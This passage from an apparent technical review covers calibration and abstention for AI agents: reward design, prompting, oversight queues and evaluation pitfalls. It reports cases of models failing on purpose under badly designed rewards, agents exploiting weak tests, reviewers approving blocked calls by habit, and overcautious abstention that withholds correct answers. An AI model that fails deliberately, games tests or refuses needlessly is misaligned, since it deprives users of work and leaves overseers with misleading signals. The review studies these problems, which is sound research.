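| Filter | Patches to review | Good fixes | Reviews per good fix | Net hours saved, 1 hour per fix | Net hours saved, 4 hours per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 20 | 8.9 | −23.9 | 35.1 |
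| Decline bugs | 39 | 8 | 4.7 | −1.4 | 23.8 |
| Also drop rejected patches | 33 | 10 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 30.0 |
| Also keep only the top quarter | 25 | 9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 28.8 |
| Also keep only the top tenth | 12 | 6 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 22.4 |

If a good fix saves one hour, reviewing every patch wastes a day of work for every seven good fixes, and the strictest filter is best. If a good fix saves four hours, reviewing all 174 patches is better than using any filter. A review saves time on average when the probability that the patch is right exceeds the review time divided by the time a good fix saves, which is 25% in the first case and 6% in the second. If a team sets its filter by the success rate of the patches shown, without counting the good ones withheld, the agent can easily abstain too often.

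The last two filters keep a fixed share of patches, which suits a team that can review only a limited number. But they pass the same number of patches when the agent is doing badly, so the success rate of the patches reviewers see can fall without any change in their workload.

A person usually reviews the tool calls that the threshold blocks. In the experiment with small models on Parallel-Multiple, blocking the 30 most uncertain of every 100 calls left 10 errors among the 70 executed calls and 11 among the 30 blocked. At that rate, an agent that makes 2,000 calls a day would send 600 to a person, and reviewing them at one minute each would take ten hours.

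This work prevents errors only if the reviewer reads the calls. Let m be the share of wrong calls that the reviewer approves anyway. The number of errors that take effect per 100 calls is then

10 + 11m

The total is 10 with perfect review, 15.5 with m = 0.5, and 21 with m = 1. The total with no threshold is also 21, so when m = 1, asking for approval only adds delay.

Requiring approval for every call probably makes this worse. The reviewer would see 79 correct calls for every 21 wrong ones, and has little reason to keep reading carefully when so few are wrong. With the threshold, 11 of the 30 calls in the queue are wrong, so careful reading catches an error more often. As agents improve, though, even blocked calls will mostly be right, and the same threshold may produce a queue that people approve by habit. A team can measure m by mixing a few calls it knows are wrong into the queue, with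 execution disabled, and counting how many the reviewers approve.

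## Training or instructing agents to report confidence and to decline

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is trained to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If a correct result scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better choice even when p is very small. To discourage guessing, developers can change the reward or, without retraining the model, state the penalty for errors in the prompt. Most tests of either approach have used question answering, and few have used tool calls or code.

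### Why guessing pays

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For a group of eight with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the last three columns show each response's score relative to the average.

| Reward for right, wrong, abstaining | Group average | Right answer | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
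|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1, −1, 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Training with the first reward discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers, even though the model fails this question most of the time. Training with the second reward encourages abstentions.

Benchmarks create the same incentive when developers use them to choose between models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, but its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks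 that give no credit for abstaining. A coding agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch.

### Charging for errors

Penalizing errors makes declining the better choice when the agent's probability of being correct is below a threshold. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −9, and declining scores 0, the threshold is 0.9. The weaknesses of a fixed penalty are that it builds a single threshold into the model and penalizes hesitant errors as heavily as confident ones.

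*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second weakness for question answering with retrieved documents. Its reward penalizes a wrong answer more if the answer's tokens had high probabilities. The reward for abstaining depends on how the other responses to the same question turned out. In the group of eight above, one of the six answers is right, and each abstention earns 0.44 with the method's default settings. If five of the six were right, each abstention would earn −0.44. GRPO already does part of this, because an abstention falls below the group's average reward when most answers are right. CalibraRL lowered mean ECE by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

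Rewards of this kind do not help a model that has already learned to decline everything. GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average, so if all eight responses abstain and receive the same reward, there is no difference to train on.

### Why the true probability is the best report

The other repair is to have the model state a probability and score that too. Let y be 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated probability. The reward is

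y − (q − y)²

or one point for a right result, minus the Brier score. A right result earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the true probability of being right is p, the expected reward is

p [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For p = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states 0.7, and 0.40 if it states either 1 or 0.4. When the report is accurate, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

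Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the two repairs are closely related. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t at random and counts the model as answering whenever its confidence q exceeds t. The examiner gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If t is drawn with density 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, a right answer earns 2q − q² on average and a wrong one −q². Since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)², this is the same reward. Using it therefore amounts to training with many error penalties at once, and the developer can choose the threshold afterwards.

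### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the formula can reward a model for failing on purpose. Without the first y, only the Brier score remains, and a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a probability of 0. Doubling the Brier term causes a milder form of this problem. The expected reward for an accurate report becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so on hard questions the model gets a higher reward by failing on purpose with q = 0. With log loss in place of the Brier score, failing on purpose gets a higher reward whenever p is below 0.65.

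Tan and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on question answering and mathematics. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B. In the altered version of HotpotQA, some of the documents needed for the answer may be missing.

| Reward | Failing on purpose pays | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
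| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 75.5% |
| Correctness − Brier | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 74.8% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | If p < 0.5 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| Correctness − log loss | If p < 0.65 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
| Brier alone | Always | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | Never | 61.1% | 19.2% | 22.6% | 74.6% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost a larger share of its right answers on hard HotpotQA questions than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, so finding little harm on one set of tasks doesn't show that a reward is safe on others.

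The hybrid in the last row gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also proper, but it penalizes overconfidence much more than the plain Brier reward does. A wrong answer stated at 0.99 confidence gets −3.6 instead of −0.98. Tan and colleagues order their safe rewards from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that tolerate underconfidence, and the trained models' errors mostly followed that order. A developer whose agent can do serious damage might want a reward that tolerates underconfidence. However, the model scored 17 percentage points lower on DeepMath with the hybrid. Although the best possible policy under the hybrid provably gains nothing from failing on purpose, training isn't guaranteed to find that policy.

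### Calibration rewards on questions and mathematics

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the plain version of the reward, y − (q − y)², under the name reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a probability. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

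| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
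| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone left the stated confidence useless for ranking answers. RLCR made it useful but lowered accuracy by about one point. On HotpotQA itself, the answer's token probability still ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, and rescaling could have corrected the token probability's calibration. RLCR's clearest advantage is on questions unlike those in training, where its AUROC is well above that of every other score.

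Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same written analysis lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and adds confidence statements during the reasoning.

On mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate classifier was equally well calibrated and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. Showing the model 500 written analyses before the reinforcement learning raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 as well, but that version got only 43.8% of questions from other fields right, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra step made the model forget other skills.

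### Uncertainty in the reward for tool decisions

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on tool calls. The agent has to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user, or say that it can't help. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrong decisions tended to have higher perplexity than right ones, and the two distributions overlapped by 34.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct decisions raised the overlap to 70.2%, because the model became confident in its mistakes too. (The paper's introduction describes the same two figures as the share of wrong decisions with low uncertainty, but the definition given with the results is the overlap.)

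Their method, TRUST, multiplies the reward for the right kind of decision by a coefficient

c = σ(m / 0.1)

where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and m is the average perplexity of the wrong decision minus that of the right one. If m is 0.1, c is 0.73, and if m is −0.1, c is 0.27. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a force that pushes wrong decisions towards higher uncertainty. As written, though, c is the same for every response to a given request. It widens the gap between right and wrong where the model already leans the right way, and narrows it where the model is confidently wrong, which is where correction matters most.

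The experiments support the method better than the formula does. TRUST brought the overlap back to 35.3%, about where the untrained model started, so it preserved the separation without improving on it. These are the results on When2Call, the benchmark on which Suri and colleagues had tried their certainty-weighted reward:

| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Accuracy | Unsupported tool calls | False direct answers |
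|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| SAGE-Agent, no training | 73.4% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |

The paper adds the two error rates and reports a total of 22.9%, down from 30.5% with ordinary training. The total fell even though unsupported tool calls tripled, and these are the more dangerous of the two errors if a call can delete data or move money. SAGE-Agent has the lowest total, at 8.9%.

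Ordinary training on single decisions also made the agent too cautious in longer tasks. On ToolSandbox, which simulates conversations involving tool use, this training raised the agent's score on tasks with missing information from 91 to 96 but lowered its overall score from 53 to 39. With TRUST, the agent scored 94 on tasks with missing information and 56 overall. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, the model scored 52% without training, 23% with ordinary training, and 50% with TRUST.

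Zhou and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on whole conversations, and a larger model labeled up to two key decisions in each. Adding these labels and the uncertainty term to the training raised the ToolSandbox score from 61 to 68.

### Telling the model what errors cost

A developer who can't retrain a model can state in the prompt how answers and abstentions will be scored. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have stronger successors. The prompt stated how much credit an abstention would earn, equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9. The models abstained more as the equivalent penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

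In a consistency check, the model answered twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This raised the score at every penalty when the prompt stated the payoffs. Under ordinary scoring, the check cut errors but also lowered accuracy, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combine three instructions in one prompt, again for factual questions only. The model has to state its confidence, it reads that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, and it gets five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile above a probability of 0.7. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway, to find out whether it had withheld an error or a right answer. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts:

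| Prompt or rule | Questions answered | Wrong among those | Errors withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |

A prompt that simply permitted "I don't know" made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the same prompt, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of questions. I-CALM avoids this excessive abstention. Of its three parts, the stated payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect.

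Zong and colleagues measure abstention quality as the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. On this measure, I-CALM beat the best alternative at the same coverage by 28.7% on average across three models. For GPT-5 mini, however, a plain threshold on stated confidence did slightly better. The threshold is also easier to adjust, because the software applies it after the model has answered.

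### Whether confidence drives the decision to abstain

Instructions about payoffs can only work well if a model's uncertainty affects what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions. They first measured GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easy the answer was to look up. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

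Researchers tested whether confidence causally affects abstention by changing the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, took the difference between the two averages, and added a small multiple of it to the activations while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

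The activations clearly affect abstention, but it is less certain that they represent confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. Their vector therefore partly encodes the tendency to choose that option, and adding it should change abstention rates whatever else it encodes. Their measure of confidence also includes the abstention option's probability, which weakens their estimate that confidence mediates 67% of the effect. The finding still fits Barkan and colleagues' experiment with paid contracts, in which a cutoff on the stated probability predicted nearly every decision.

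A model that abstains when its confidence is low can still abstain on many questions it would have answered correctly. When GPT-4o could abstain, its wrong answers fell from 36% to 13% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 64% to 30%. The prompt had warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

The effect of stating a confidence threshold in a prompt also depends on the wording. Gemma hardly reacted to an instruction to abstain below a given confidence, although the same prompt worked for the other models. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. With a threshold of 100%, 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate.

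### From questions to code and tools

Of these methods, only TRUST was tested on tool calls, and none was tested on writing programs. The closest evidence for agents that search or run code comes from Xuan and colleagues, who rewarded small models for accurate confidence. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21 even between one set of questions and another, so a developer shouldn't expect a model trained to doubt its trivia answers to also doubt its patches.

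In principle, RLCR's reward is easy to add for a coding agent, because it needs only a stated probability and a pass or fail for each run. But it trains the agent to predict whether a patch will pass the tests rather than whether it is correct. If 90% of an agent's patches pass and only 70% are correct, the reward is highest when the agent's stated confidence averages 0.9. That confidence would look perfectly calibrated on the tests but be 20 points too high as an estimate of correctness. If training also teaches the agent to exploit gaps in the tests, its confidence will rise along with its pass rate. The fix would be better tests rather than a different scoring rule.

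Rewarding certainty without checking correctness is even worse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewarding a model for its own certainty when it writes programs. As training narrowed the range of outputs, the model became confident in its LiveCodeBench solutions whether or not they were correct.

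## Testing whether a confidence method works

To test a confidence method, a developer needs a set of agent outputs, the method's score for each output, and a label recording whether the output was correct. Wrong labels or a poor choice of metric or tasks can make the method look much better or worse than it is.

### Check the labels

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs and 80 are right. Weak tests pass all 80 and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 90 programs count as right. If the agent states 90% confidence for every program, it looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is ten points too high. The measured selective risk is also wrong. If the system delivers every program, the measured risk is 10% and the true risk is 20%.

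Tests that are too strict cause the opposite error. The last column of the table shows what happens to a score that ranks every right program above every wrong one if programs are mislabeled at random.

| Tests | Programs that count as right | An agent that states 80% | An agent that states 90% | AUROC of a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80 | is calibrated | is 10 points too high | 1.00 |
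| Pass 10 wrong programs | 90 | looks 10 points too low | looks calibrated | 0.94 |
| Reject 10 right programs | 70 | looks 10 points too high | looks 20 points too high | 0.83 |

Both errors are common in benchmarks for coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.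 The research organization Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for its error rate, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

These errors matter more as agents improve. An agent that solves 80% of the benchmark fails about 100 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If an agent solves 31 of the flawed tasks, the other 51 make up about half of its failures, and its AUROC depends heavily on whether its confidence happens to be low on those tasks. Memorized solutions also distort the results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or task descriptions from the benchmark. A model has good reason to be confident in a fix it has memorized, but that confidence is weak evidence about how it will do on a new bug.

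A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use it. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of tasks broken, and engineers judged 34.1% broken. Both groups looked only at the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they may have missed others. Weak tests are probably the most undercounted problem, because when an incomplete patch passes, there is no failure to investigate.

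Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro for the overconfidence results described earlier, so about 30 of their tasks may be broken. In the most extreme case, where the agents solved all 30 and the tests rejected every solution, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate would be 57% instead of 27%, close to its average estimate of 61% after the work. Gemini 3 Pro's would be 52%, still far below its estimate of 77%. The true effect must be smaller, since some broken tasks have weak tests and the agents would have failed others anyway. Label errors can't fully explain Gemini's overconfidence, but they could account for a good part of Claude's.

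Software maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes good tests. The evaluation organization METR (2026) paid maintainers to review patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues and found that they would not merge many of the patches that passed the tests. Maintainers can reject a working patch for its style, so a developer has to decide whether the confidence score should predict passing tests, correct behavior or acceptance.

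For tool calls, Ye and colleagues compare each call's syntax tree with a reference. This can reject a call that would do the same job with a value the reference doesn't include. Leaving out cases can also affect the results. Excluding calls with broken syntax removed 168 of 1,000 requests for Gemma-3-4B and at most 38 for any other model, though in this study counting those calls as errors gave nearly the same ranking of methods.

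Some outcomes need a judge, such as whether a customer-service agent broke company policy. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model for this and list its reliability as a limitation. If the judge tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent, it will approve the mistakes the agent is most confident about, and the agent's confidence will look more accurate than it is.

A developer can correct for label errors by having people check a random sample of the outputs that passed and another of those that failed. The true success rate is then

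share that passed × share of those that are right + share that failed × share of those that are right

For the 100 programs with weak tests, this gives 0.9 × 80/90 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.80. Correcting a calibration curve requires the same calculation for each group of programs with similar confidence, so it needs a larger sample.

### Choose a metric that fits the decision

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
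| AUROC | How often a right output scores above a wrong one |
| ECE and smooth ECE | How far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies |
| Brier score | How far stated probabilities are from individual outcomes |
| Risk-coverage area | The error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all levels of coverage |
| Prediction-rejection ratio | How much of the possible error reduction the score achieves up to a given share of rejections |
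| Risk at fixed coverage | The error rate when the system acts in, say, 70% of cases |

ECE can jump when scores barely change. Suppose half the outputs have a confidence of 0.499 and are all right, while the other half have 0.501 and are all wrong. If the boundary between two groups lies at 0.5, ECE is 0.50. Adding 0.002 to every confidence puts all the outputs in one group, and ECE drops to 0.002. Smooth ECE, which Ye and colleagues use, replaces the groups with a weighted average over nearby scores. For outcomes yᵢ and confidences cᵢ, it is

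∫ | (1/n) Σᵢ K(t, cᵢ) (yᵢ − cᵢ) | dt

where K is a bell-shaped weight that is largest when cᵢ is close to t. The method sets the width of the bell equal to the resulting error. In the example, smooth ECE is about 0.02 before and after the shift.

The risk-coverage area comes from accepting outputs one at a time, starting with the most confident, and averaging the error rates along the way. It depends on how often the agent is wrong, so Ye and colleagues rescale it:

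normalized area = (area − area for a perfect ranking) / (area for a random ranking − area for a perfect ranking)

The normalized area is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For the ten tool calls in the first worked example, the three areas are 0.24, 0.11 and 0.40, and the normalized area is 0.46.

The prediction-rejection ratio starts from the uncertain end. It uses the area under the curve of error rate against the share of outputs rejected, up to a limit such as 30%:

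ratio = (area for random rejection − area for the score) / (area for random rejection − area for perfect rejection)

Rejecting one, two or three of the ten calls at random leaves the expected error rate among the remaining calls at 40%. Rejecting them by a perfect score would lower it to 33%, 25% and 14%, respectively. The actual score lowers it to 33%, 38% and 29%. The ratio of the actual score's total reduction to the perfect score's is 0.43.

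The ranking of methods can depend on the metric, as these results from Ye and colleagues on the four answerable tasks show. Lower values are better for the area and smooth ECE.

| Score | AUROC | Normalized area | Ratio, up to 30% rejected | Ratio, up to 50% rejected | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of token uncertainties | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.147 |
| Maximum token uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.075 |
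| Semantic entropy, syntax trees | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 | – |

Each score comes first in at least one column. Semantic entropy does well when the system rejects few calls, but it has the worst normalized area. This is probably because many calls have ten equivalent samples and therefore an entropy of zero, so the score can't pick out the safest of them. The 30% column is the relevant one for a system that abstains in a fifth of cases, while the error rate at 10% coverage is relevant for one that acts only in its safest tenth. The lead of 0.43 over 0.40 is smaller than the standard error for a single model, which is about 0.05.

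Stated confidences are often round numbers, so it matters how AUROC treats ties. Rabanser and colleagues and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* both print a formula that gives no credit for a tie. Taken literally, that formula gives 0.67 instead of 0.71 for the ten tool calls, and 0 instead of 0.5 for a constant confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues also combine calibration and discrimination into a single predictability score, one minus the Brier score. This score depends on accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. It can rise with the success rate even if the agent's confidence stays uninformative. The Brier skill score avoids this problem.

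For long tasks, each run should count once. If a developer labels every step with the run's outcome and pools the steps, a failed run of 50 steps has ten times the weight of a successful run of five. Zhang and colleagues reduce each run's step confidences to one number before computing calibration. On ALFWorld, the best method depended on the metric. When that number was the last step's confidence, keeping past doubts in the agent's memory gave the lowest ECE (0.11, compared with 0.21 for reflection alone), while reflection alone gave the lowest Brier score (0.20, compared with 0.22 for memory alone). These methods also change how often the agent succeeds, which affects both metrics, so the scores don't reflect confidence estimation alone.

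### Test on a realistic mix of tasks

A confidence score can rank outputs perfectly within every task and still do poorly when one threshold is used for all tasks. Suppose that on one task the right outputs score 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.7, while on another the right outputs score 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.4. AUROC is 1.0 on each task. If the two tasks are the same size and half of the outputs on each are right, then a quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong output have the right one at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.7. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75, and no single threshold separates right outputs from wrong ones.

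Pooling easy and hard tasks can also make a confidence score look better. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and always states 0.9, and solves 10% of hard tasks and always states 0.1. Within each group, its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures, so the AUROC is 0.5, but across equal numbers of easy and hard tasks the AUROC is 0.90. Such a score can help a team decide which kind of task to delegate, but it can't identify the bad patches among the easy tasks.

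Combining tasks can lower or raise a method's AUROC, and both happened in the tool-call experiments by Ye and colleagues. Average token uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76 on the four separate tasks but 0.71 when they were combined. The AUROC for the number of tokens in a call was 0.49 to 0.58 on the separate tasks and rose to 0.61 on the combined set, probably because requests that need several calls require longer outputs and are also harder. AUROC therefore has to be computed on the mix of tasks, unlike accuracy, which can be calculated as a weighted average of the accuracies on each task.

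The mix of test tasks should match what the agent will face in use. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agent rankings and deployment decisions vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the runtime, the judge and how researchers set up the held-out data. If the future mix is unknown, results for each kind of task at one shared threshold are more useful than a pooled figure.

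### Collect enough successes and failures

An AUROC from a small test is very imprecise. For n₁ successes, n₀ failures and an AUROC of A, a common approximation of the standard error (SE) is

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁ n₀)

with Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). With 35 successes, 65 failures and an AUROC of 0.62, the standard error is 0.06. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.74, so the score could be useless or fairly good. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many tasks.

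Comparing two methods is even harder. If each method is tested on a separate set of tasks, a researcher needs about 1,700 tasks per set to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between true AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.66. Testing both methods on the same outputs helps, because hard cases then affect both. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.7, about 500 tasks give the same chance.

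Tests of a strong agent's confidence scores are often imprecise because the agent fails on few tasks. With 100 tasks and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.045 if half the outputs are wrong, but roughly 0.1 if only five are. Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. An agent that succeeds on 90% of these fails only two or three, so estimates of how well its confidence separates successes from failures are very rough.

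Repeating each task doesn't fully solve this, because runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. If m runs per task have outcomes with correlation ρ, they are worth as much as

total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five runs on each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, but with ρ = 0.5 they are worth only 43. A bootstrap, which estimates the standard error by resampling the data many times, should therefore resample whole tasks rather than single runs.

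Overlapping test sets can similarly make evidence look stronger than it is. Ye and colleagues report results on ten sets built from the same few groups of requests, so they do not treat a win on each set as independent evidence. They instead compare methods across their eight models. The smallest p-value this kind of test can give is 0.008, and only when one method wins on all eight models.

### Compare with simple baselines

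The simplest baseline is a constant probability equal to the agent's success rate on a calibration set. The raw confidences that models stated for their finished SWE-bench Pro patches do not beat this baseline.

Output length is another baseline. It has little value for tool calls, but on ALFWorld the number of steps predicted success better than the agents' own estimates did. If a new score tends to grow with output length, the developer should also test it among outputs of similar length.

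When token probabilities are available, the summed likelihood of one output is a hard baseline to beat for tool calls. Likelihood is weaker for programs, so the plain entropy of the behavioural clusters is a better comparison there. Developers should also compare a trained score with a simple one refitted on the same labeled cases, so that both can learn the base rate.

Methods that use extra computation should be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount. If a method draws ten samples, the baseline should also get ten. The bug-finding review of patches used about twice as much computation as the ordinary one, so a fair control would be the average of two ordinary reviews. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the share of samples in the largest group did almost as well as entropy computed from the same groups, so the entropy formula adds little.

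Researchers often try many scores and report the best, which favors lucky results. With 35 successes and 65 failures, the best of 12 unrelated, useless scores will have an AUROC of about 0.60 on average. Choosing the score, prompt and threshold on one set of tasks and reporting results on another avoids this problem. Broecker and colleagues set the threshold of their "I don't know" filter this way, using the training data, though they recognized that it might overfit.

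### Repeat the runs

A single run per task may not be enough, because agents often give different results on the same task with the same setup. Wiedmann and colleagues measured this with agents operating specialist scientific models. They varied the information, reasoning, instructions to verify, time limit and model size, and ran each of the 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished some of the five runs but not others. The share ranged from 18% for astronomy questions to 72% for predicting the structure of RNA.

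The scores varied almost as much. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance, and repeating the same configuration accounted for the other 54%. If a single run has reliability R (here 0.46), the average of k runs has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Five runs raise it to 0.81, which fits Wiedmann and colleagues' advice to use about five. With failed attempts included, R is 0.39, and it takes seven runs to exceed 0.8.

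Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this variation, because rounding in parallel computations and changes in server load can still alter the output. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it and ran every task five times, but outcomes were still inconsistent for all 15 models. They measure consistency by the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The measure is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails. With only five runs, however, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on every task scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the small number of runs can inflate a low score.

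This variation limits how well any forecast made before the work starts can perform. Suppose half the tasks succeed in 80% of runs and the other half in 20%. A forecast that gives each task its exact probability of success is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.80 because it gives the same score to successful and failed runs of the same task. A developer can estimate this maximum by running each task several times. An AUROC of 0.62 is a better result if the maximum is 0.80 than if it is close to 1.

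A test of a confidence method also has to include runs that never finish. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, between 62% and 95% of runs finished, depending on the task. Leaving out the rest would limit the results to runs that ended with an answer. A developer can instead count each timeout as a failure and use the last confidence the agent stated before it.

### Test again after a change

Calibration results apply to a whole setup, including the prompt and the tools. Wiedmann and colleagues found that calibration was better when the agent had more information about the task, and also when it had a tool that checked its answer against the reference solution.

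Success rates can also change while the model stays the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software, environments and token limits in its SWE-bench Verified tests, and scores rose significantly. Such an upgrade can make a model look less overconfident even if its confidence estimates haven't improved, and a worse tool can have the opposite effect.

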